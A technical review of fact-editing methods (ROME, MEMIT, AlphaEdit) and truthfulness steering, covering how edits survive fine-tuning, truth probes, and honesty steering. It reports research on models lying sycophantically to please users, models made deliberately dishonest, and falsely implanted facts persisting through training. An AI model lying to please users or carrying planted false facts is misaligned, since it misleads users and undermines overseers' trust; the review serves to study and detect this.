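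Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models tested. By 10,000, it had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, but it did not recover on the other two. It is hard to see how thousands of further edits could restore lost ones, and they leave open whether the recovery on GPT-J is a measurement error.

After 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU exam had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on a set of yes-or-no reading questions had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound similar, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit therefore postpones the damage by several thousand edits but does not prevent it.

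The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their probability scores were good. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the original code's text-generation function. Replacing it helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text from the same models, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

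Developers routinely fine-tune a model for new tasks. If fine-tuning erased edits, they would have to repeat their corrections each time. If edits survived, false facts that someone had planted in a model would carry over to every version built on it.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They made up to 10,000 edits and then trained the models on material unrelated to the edits, mostly commonsense questions. Some runs changed all the weights. Others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, or a variant called DoRA.

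The next table gives the percentage of successful edits for 1,000 facts from zsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer itself.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
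| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

The dash replaces a figure that Cheng and colleagues report as the same for 100 and 1,000 edits, which may be a copying error. Their results also repeat the MEMIT figures for Llama 2 under CounterFact, where they do not fit the surrounding figures.

Fine-tuning usually erased a substantial share of the edits. LoRA fine-tuning cut the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all the weights does the most damage, with an average relative loss of 38%, compared with 29% or 30% for the other two types of fine-tuning. But that loss varied widely by model, from 4.5% on GPT-J to 35% on GPT-2 XL and 74% on Llama 2.

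They report as a main result that fine-tuning undid 25.27% of the successful AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, but this figure is inconsistent with their others. In the same setting, with 10,000 edits and LoRA, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which would require at least 44% of the successful edits to fail.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits decay more

AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's after fine-tuning. With 100 edits on Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.4 points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Part of the difference comes from the methods' success rates before fine-tuning. With 1,000 edits, only about half of MEMIT's edits had worked initially, so the two methods ended within 4 points of each other. With 10,000 edits on GPT-2 XL, however, LoRA erased more of MEMIT's edits than of AlphaEdit's.

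Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because it makes them in directions that have almost no effect on the model's other outputs. Changes in those directions barely affect the fine-tuning loss, so further training can overwrite the edits.

This explains why training would not repair damage to an edit, but not what causes the damage. The gradient for a weight matrix is a product of the layer's input and an error signal, a property MEND exploits. If the inputs during fine-tuning have no component in the directions AlphaEdit uses, neither does the gradient. The damage may come from changes in other layers, or from training inputs that use these directions more than the Wikipedia sample did. Cheng and colleagues did not test their explanation separately.

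In their measurements, fine-tuning shifted activations much further than editing did, in many more layers, and in a direction almost at right angles to the shift from editing. The edits that survived had shifted activations more than those that did not.

### Edits that held or improved

MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL became slightly more successful when Cheng and colleagues trained all the weights, whether the model had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. The largest rise was from 77.9% to 81.2%. On Llama 2 with 10,000 MEMIT edits, LoRA left the success rate at 48.6%. On GPT-J with up to 1,000 edits, training all the weights lowered the success rate of either editing method by about one point at most.

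Edits also survived better on CounterFact, where the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, the success rate was 98.9% before LoRA and 99.2% after it. For some of those edits, the new answer may have become much less probable while remaining more probable than the old one.

Unrelated training can make a failed edit work. In one example, researchers edited a model to give French as the native language of Symeon of Polotsk. The edited model still answered Russian, and switched to French only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the same batch can suppress one another, so a blocked edit can take effect if fine-tuning erases the one blocking it.

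### Edited facts compared with pretrained ones

Fine-tuning may also make a model forget facts from pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, therefore compared 50 edited facts with 100 true facts the model already knew. With most methods, they made each edit in a separate copy of the model. They also removed from the fine-tuning data texts that shared key words with the facts, so that fine-tuning could not directly teach or contradict them.

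After Llama 3 8B was trained on instructions and responses, it still gave 37.4% of the answers edited with ROME, compared with 82.4% of the pretrained ones. When facts were edited by fine-tuning a single layer, it gave 63.4% of the edited answers and 83.1% of the pretrained ones. With MALMEN, a trained editor like MEND, the rates were nearly equal, at 81.5% and 81.7%. The MALMEN edits were still less durable than the pretrained facts, because recall of the edits had started at 100%, while editing had already reduced recall of the pretrained facts to about 80% and further training barely changed it.

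The type of training also mattered. On GPT-2 XL, ROME edits survived poorly after training on web text, film-review classification or instructions, but they survived better than any other method's edits after training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits.

A high initial probability did not ensure that an edit lasted. Right after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts it learned in pretraining. In one case, an edit changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, with a probability of 99.2%. After two passes of training on the web text, the top answer was Intel, at 24.7%, and neither Apple nor Microsoft was in the top three.

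When fine-tuning erased an edit in Wen and Zhang's experiments, the original answer rarely came back, and Cheng and colleagues found similar cases. One edit had changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning erased it, the model answered London. Guo and colleagues recovered many original answers, but they did so by retraining on true facts of the same kind. Unrelated fine-tuning can therefore remove an unwanted edit, but it doesn't reliably restore the original answer.

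Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because they appear in pretraining in many wordings and are stored across many layers, whereas an edit relies on one wording and a few layers. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a model uses an implanted fact more widely after training on varied documents than on paraphrases of one description. However, the edited facts in this comparison were also all false, and the researchers had picked cases where the model gave the true answer with high confidence. An edit that adds a true fact that nothing in the model contradicts might last longer.

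### Training only some of the layers

If an edit changes a single layer, leaving that layer out of later training should help protect the edit. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited layer 10 and then trained only five adjacent layers. The fewest edits survived when the five were centred on layer 10, and more survived when they excluded it. In another test, they edited layer 1 and trained only the layers after a chosen point. When that point was layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones.

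Cheng and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They edited CounterFact facts with AlphaEdit, reportedly only in Llama 2, and trained different sets of layers.

| Layers trained | Success with 100 edits | Success with 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Only the other layers | 72.0 | 60.3 |

They conclude that training only the unedited layers erases more edits than training the whole model, and suggest that each layer changes more when fewer layers are trained.

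The figures for training all layers are doubtful. Before rounding, they are 98.00% and 90.55%, identical to the paper's main results for GPT-2 XL after DoRA. The main results for Llama 2 are 61.0% and 56.9% with DoRA, and 66.0% and 52.4% with LoRA. By these figures, training only the other layers preserved somewhat more edits than training all layers, so the surprising result disappears.

Both studies found that edits survive better when training avoids the edited layers, though the advantage in Llama 2 was small. They differ on how well this protects the edits, probably because their designs differed. Wen and Zhang made one edit per model and trained either five layers or only layers after the edit. Cheng and colleagues made 100 or 1,000 edits across several layers and trained all the remaining layers, before and after the edited ones. An edit works only if the subject still produces roughly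 the key the edit was written for, and training earlier layers can change that key. Training later layers doesn't change the key, but it can change how the model uses the value the key retrieves.

The studies also used different models, training data and definitions of success, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most. On this evidence, the safest way to preserve a single edit is to train only layers well after the edited one. Freezing only the edited layers protects large batches of edits poorly. In Llama 2, the success rate still fell by a quarter with 100 edits and by 40% with 1,000.

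## Whether truthfulness steering works beyond the data it was built from, 2024 to 2026

A steering vector is stored outside the model's weights, so further training can't overwrite it as it can an edit, unless someone converts the vector into a weight change, as the 2026 method Steer2Edit does. But the vector only helps if it has the same effect on a new topic, under a new prompt, in a later version of the model, and hundreds of words into an answer. ITI's directions, which came from TruthfulQA, raised scores on three other benchmarks by at most five points.

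### The dispute over a general truth direction

Researchers who trained truth probes on one kind of statement and tested them on another got conflicting results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement through earlier papers. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained these failures by finding that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace rather than along a single direction. Azizian and colleagues (2025) reported that truth directions from different tasks are nearly at right angles.

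A small example shows how a second dimension can cause the failure on negation. Suppose true and false affirmative statements have activations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while true and false negated statements have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first coordinate tracks truth, and the second does too, but with its sign reversed when the statement contains "not". Training a probe only on affirmative statements produces the direction (1, 1), which gives every negated statement a score of zero. Training only on negated statements produces (1, −1), at a right angle to the first. The direction (1, 0) would separate true from false in both groups, but training on either group alone doesn't produce it.

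Poor transfer and perpendicular directions therefore don't rule out a shared truth direction. Ying and colleagues argue this in general terms, and add that a model with a shared direction can also have narrower ones. They hypothesize that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from some that work on all kinds of statement to others that work on only one.

### Five types of truth and two types of lying

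Ying and colleagues tested the hypothesis mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using statements of five types.

| Type | Counted as true | Counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c* | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* never equals *c* |
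| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

For each of the first four types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements, half of them false, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

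Two more datasets concern lying. To build the one on sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred one of the options. If the model first answered A but switched to D when the user preferred D, the new answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user preferred A and the model answered A. The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement. Llama switched its answer in 8.5% of cases.

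For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the probe ranks the dishonest example higher more often than not.

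Each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of its own type, and a probe for any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. But these five probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

Calling a true statement a lie because the user wanted a falsehood is a labelling choice. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0 on that dataset, but the probes scored 0.55, so the instruction to play a dishonest person seems to have disrupted whatever signal they detected. The failure on sycophantic lying is more serious for anyone who wants truthful answers, because nobody told the model to lie.

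One probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. So a general direction exists, although it had not been found by training on any single dataset. This is consistent with an earlier result cited by Ying and colleagues, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised well.

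The joint probe's training data included examples of every type of lie in the test, and Ying and colleagues warn that the probe might still miss a new type. Training a detector may also help little. In some of the tests Anthropic reported, lie detectors made by fine-tuning language models barely beat models that were prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often did better.

### Why right angles can mislead

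Azizian and colleagues' near-right angles came from cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It treats every dimension equally. In Llama's 8,192-dimensional activations, Ying and colleagues found that the data vary along fewer than 100 dimensions. Differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions hardly affect how they classify anything, but still lower their cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

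$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. Weighted by the variances, their similarity is 0.998, because both probes rank almost every statement by its first coordinate.

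Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. Computing the weighted similarity requires both data and a trained probe from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

To show that narrow directions exist alongside general ones, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction classified every domain with 85% to 100% accuracy. After removing several shared directions, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. These were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

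### Detecting truth without controlling it

Ying and colleagues then used the directions for steering. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same kind, such as the name of another person. For each question *q*, they measured how far the model favoured the correct answer:

$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

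The researchers added each direction to the MLP output at layer 15 and measured the change in the log-probability difference between the correct and wrong answers. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the figures use natural logarithms, these changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, respectively.

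The effects were close to zero on the 10% of questions where the model was least confident in the correct answer, including those where it preferred the wrong one. Where it was most confident, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the right one. This kind of steering reinforces correct answers the model already favours but does little to correct its mistakes.

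The wrong answers came from unrelated questions, so most were easy to reject, and the model did not have to write anything. A harder test might show larger gains or losses. Still, steering with the general direction made factual answers slightly worse, even though that direction was the best available detector across domains.

A direction that works well as a probe can have side effects when used for steering. Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations separates true from false statements of fact and is zero for sycophancy cases. A second coordinate separates honest from sycophantic answers and is zero for statements of fact. The direction (1, 1) then classifies both kinds of case correctly, even if no part of the model uses the sum of the two coordinates. Steering along this direction while the model answers a factual question changes the first coordinate, as intended, but also changes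 the second by the same amount.

Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a mixture of this kind. In their test, steering with the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the score on factual questions even more than steering with the general direction, so a mixture containing it could plausibly do harm. They conclude that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

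Marks and Tegmark had already found that probes with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their directions steered. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found no relationship between a probe's accuracy and the effect of steering in one comparison. That comparison covered only four settings per model, and most of its probes were not much better than chance.

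### Inputs that move the wrong way

ITI's results, like most others, are averages, which can hide inputs on which steering backfires. To look at individual inputs, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, including TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*).

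For each question, they subtracted the model's raw score for the other option from its raw score for the desired one, and repeated this with the vector multiplied by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5. The question's steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences across the seven values. If the difference rises steadily from −2 to 4 over that range, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the desired answer less likely.

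Every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. A vector can therefore have a positive average effect and still push a large minority of answers the wrong way.

Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced their data so that the desired option was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, many vectors worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter or word, and the favoured one differed between datasets. This bias explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Correcting the model's general preference for a letter would not remove the bias, because it lies in how much steering changes the model's answer.

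Tan and colleagues also built vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, such as one where the user explicitly asked for the opposite behaviour. Vectors that worked under the original prompt usually still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their use, because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not already show.

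Largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, so how well steering works probably depends more on the behaviour or the data than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for the cause in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these behaviours.

A steering vector is the average of many differences, one for each pair of examples. Suppose one dataset has two pairs, both with the difference (2, 0), and another has two pairs with the differences (3, 3) and (1, −3). Both datasets give the vector (2, 0). This vector equals both differences in the first dataset, but its cosine similarities with the differences in the second are only 0.71 and 0.32. Braun found that datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

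A second predictor was how clearly the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of each group along that line, the measure is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

The groups formed tight, separate clusters in the datasets that were easiest to steer. They overlapped in the hardest ones, so adding the average difference could not turn a typical example of one group into a typical example of the other. Braun attributes this to a single straight direction being a poor approximation of some behaviours. Both measures use only the training data, so a developer could calculate them before steering, but the evidence for them is a correlation within one fairly old model.

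Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with vectors from one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a behaviour closer to honesty. They planted a hint at a wrong answer in each question, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of three models. There it raised the rate of mentioning the professor's hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Vectors built from a different hint or dataset worked about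 as well as matching ones, and the size of the effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied the vector.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt with a few solved examples had already done better than ITI on LLaMA-7B. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods more broadly by steering the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models towards many concepts. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and both beat the existing methods that act on activations. Difference of means and similar methods were best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The benchmark shows the same gap between detection and control, although it does not test truthfulness.

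Sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks. These are separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers had hoped to steer models by turning individual features up or down. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues' comparison understated their performance. When features were selected and labelled using supervised data, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning. The choice of feature therefore explains part of the poor result, though this does not put sparse autoencoders ahead of prompting.

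In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison focused on honesty, covering 32 models that researchers had made dishonest in various ways (*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*). The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, which cuts dishonesty by about half. Steering cut dishonesty by only about 15%.

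The figure for steering comes from *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a blog post by the developers of newer steering methods. They dispute the pessimistic conclusion and attribute much of the weak performance to poor training data and a poor choice of layer.

To build their own steering direction, they ran Llama 3.3 70B on 50 scenarios, once with an honest system prompt and once with a malicious one, and trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two sets of answers by their activations. They tried steering at every layer, and it worked best near layer 26 of 80.

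They also changed when the model is steered. The usual method adds the same vector at every token, but their two alternatives change a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. The "target" method moves the activation to a fixed point on the honest side. The "mirror" method moves it across the boundary by an amount that grows with its distance from the boundary, so activations close to the boundary barely change.

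The main test was *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The next table also shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the unsteered model's on ordinary requests, with 50% meaning no loss of quality. The last column shows how often the impostors' opponents won the deception game Among Us when the impostors were steered towards honesty.

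| Steering method | Honesty on MASK | Preferred on ordinary requests | Opponents' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 50 | 49 |
| Same vector everywhere | 77.1 | 9 | – |
| Target | 81.2 | 9 | 95 |
| Mirror | 75.5 | 42 | 80 |

On Llama, the target method cut dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, but the steered model's answers to ordinary requests were nearly always worse than the unsteered model's. The developers say this happened because activations during ordinary tasks often fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method moved many tokens that needed no correction. The method did not worsen ordinary answers on a second model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The mirror method's result on Llama is more useful because it achieved most of the gain in honesty with much less harm to ordinary answers.

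Impostors steered with the target method may have lost the game partly because the same side effect made them play badly, so the 80% for the mirror method is better evidence that honesty gave them away. The game is further from the training data than MASK, because the steering direction came from malicious prompts and MASK also uses prompts to pressure models to lie.

These results show that careful steering can improve honesty far more than one would expect from the earlier 15% result. The post compares its methods only with an unsteered model and other ways of steering, so it doesn't establish whether steering works better than prompting the model to be honest or fine-tuning it for honesty.

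Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that deliberately dishonest models often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed what a model treats as true, the model may have no honest answer for steering to bring out, and a failure on that model is little evidence about the method.

### From one version of a model to the next

Ying and colleagues found that post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chat assistant, changes how truth directions relate to one another. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The same shift appeared in two Qwen models, but only when they constrained the probes' weights more strongly. They suggest that the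 shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

A steering direction built from a base model can still affect the model after post-training. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used base models to build vectors that control a model's stated confidence, then added them to the chat versions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally reported an average confidence of 87.8%. The base model's vector moved this to 95.8% at the strongest positive setting and 11.4% at the strongest negative one. Stated confidence shifted the same way in two other models.

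Stated confidence is distinct from truthfulness, and in the models Miao and Ungar tested, it was barely related to accuracy. The directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity below 0.04. Ordinary cosine similarity can miss a real overlap, but their steering results also support this conclusion. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, steering its confidence made its answers less accurate. So they let the model answer without steering, estimated its accuracy from its activations, and steered only a separate response in which it stated its confidence. This reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 4 to 7.

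The honesty direction from *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* also worked after the model was trained further. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice made it misbehave on unrelated topics and lowered its honesty on MASK to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised honesty to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Steering was less effective against the wider misbehaviour, lowering the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, compared with none from the original model.

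With the same vector, an automated investigator found hidden behaviours in other fine-tuned models 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. The developers were only about 60% confident that a vector would still work after the changes models undergo in practice, because both kinds of fine-tuning may have been small compared with a full round of post-training.

### Recovery partway through an answer

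A model may also counteract steering while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question and kept the vector on throughout the answer. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions, it first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray mention of Snell's law, a law of optics.

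The researchers set the strength of each vector so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it missed any answer that returned to the topic without one.

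Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, without detecting the added vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic beginning of an answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with only about half of the steered model's, so the vector makes recovery harder.

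The text that follows a restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's text in three situations. It scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. The rise from 8.7 to 30.4 shows that relevant context helps counteract the vector. The score may be higher still after corrections because their wording is better context than ordinary text, or other mechanisms may be involved. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, so these features contribute to restarts but don't fully explain them.

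Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a larger effect, raising the restart rate to 31.7% and the share of improved answers to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same resistance could interfere with ITI and other steering meant to make models safer. They did not test steering towards honesty, and their results may not carry over. An off-topic answer is easy to recognise from its text, but an answer steered towards the truth still addresses the question, so the model may have nothing to correct. It could be a bigger problem if steering makes a model begin with an unfamiliar true claim, because the model may then "correct" it to the popular misconception.

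## Fact editing and steering compared and combined, 2025 to 2026

ROME changes a model's weights and ITI shifts its activations, but either change can be permanent or temporary. Someone can store ITI's vectors in the weights, or load a ROME edit for a single question and then remove it. The more fundamental difference is that a ROME edit affects some inputs much more than others, while ITI applies the same change to every input.

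### One formula for both methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe several ways of changing a model with one equation. Take a layer that multiplies its input *k* by a matrix *W* and adds a bias vector *b*. Changing *W* and *b* changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta h = \Delta W\,k + \Delta b$$

Only the first of the two terms depends on the input. Adding a steering vector to the layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias.

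The comparison of ROME and ITI below follows from the equations that Meng and colleagues and Li and colleagues published. ROME leaves the bias alone. It adds the gap between the new value and the old one, multiplied by the fraction derived earlier, here called $g(k)$:

$$\Delta h_{ROME} = g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

This fraction works as a gate. It is exactly 1 for the edited subject's key, and it should be close to 0 for other keys.

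ITI leaves the matrix alone and adds a constant to each layer:

$$\Delta h_{ITI} = \alpha \sum_h \sigma_h\, Q_h\,\theta_h$$

Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 chat model with these constants stored in its bias weights. This applies the steering slightly more broadly than steering only the generated tokens, because the biases also act on the prompt.

In the earlier two-dimensional ROME example, the gap was (−1, 1). The table compares the edit with a constant shift of the same size.

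| Key | Output before | Gate | After ROME | After the constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.8, 1.8) | (−1, 2) |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 0 | (4, −1) | (3, 0) |

Both changes give the edited subject its new value, but the constant shift produces a total squared error of 10 on the old keys, compared with 1.6 for ROME.

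ROME's gate is linear, so it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. When the key is (1, −1), the gate is −0.6, and the edit pushes the output away from the new value.

Whether a method's effect depends on the input does not reliably distinguish editing from steering. Some steering methods remove a direction *d* from the activations instead of adding a vector. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to build this removal into a weight matrix by replacing *W* with $W - dd^{\top}W$. This is a rank-one weight change, like ROME's, and its effect depends on how much of *d* the matrix's output already contained. *WAQS* (2026) notes that ITI-style directions stay fixed because the gradient of a linear probe is the same everywhere. With a nonlinear probe, the direction varies with the activation, but the model must recompute it for every token. *WAQS* aims to avoid this recomputation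 by using quadratic probes and absorbing the steering into the weights.

A change that depends on the input does not necessarily have fewer side effects. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct changes to an MLP layer's second matrix, the kind that ROME edits, to push Gemma 2 9B or Qwen 2.5 7B towards a concept. They then varied the strength of each change. All three methods had similar effects. As the strength grew, the model favoured the concept more, up to a limit, but became less likely to give a coherent and relevant answer of any kind. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong changes, whether or not they depend on the input, push activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. The concepts were general tendencies, such as power-seeking, so the experiment does not test changes confined to one subject.

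The formula is exact for a single layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a wider equivalence between changing weights and changing activations, but the equivalence is approximate and may fail when the changes are large. Training both together worked better than training either alone.

### An outdated fact and a misconception

The table compares a single ROME edit with ITI as Li and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-7B.

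| | ROME | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | The subject, the relation and the new answer | True and false answers to about 40 or more questions |
| What changes | One MLP matrix in one layer | The output of 48 attention heads, or the bias of the layers they belong to |
| Reach | Inputs whose key resembles the subject's | Every token the model generates |
| Side effects | Errors about similar subjects and the subject's other properties | More non-answers and worse predictions of ordinary text |
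| How to undo it | Subtract the update or restore the old matrix | Set *α* to zero or subtract the stored bias |

Once either change is in the weights, further training can weaken it.

Suppose a model still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki now holds the post. ROME corrects this by writing a key for "OpenAI" and a value for the new name into the matrix. After this edit, the gate is close to 1 wherever "OpenAI" appears in the input.

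The gate responds to the subject but hardly to the relation. In "OpenAI has its headquarters in", the key at "OpenAI" cannot depend on the words that follow it, so the layer adds the same shift as it would for a question about the chief scientist. Later attention heads have to use the shift for one question and ignore it for the other. This is probably part of why Cohen and colleagues found that edited models gave wrong answers about a subject's other properties.

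ITI does not supply Pachocki's name to the model. If the model's training text ended before the appointment, no shift along a truth direction can add the name, and at best the model declines to answer. If the model has seen both names, the shift might favour the newer one, but nothing in the method ensures this. Even steering along the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found made factual answers slightly worse.

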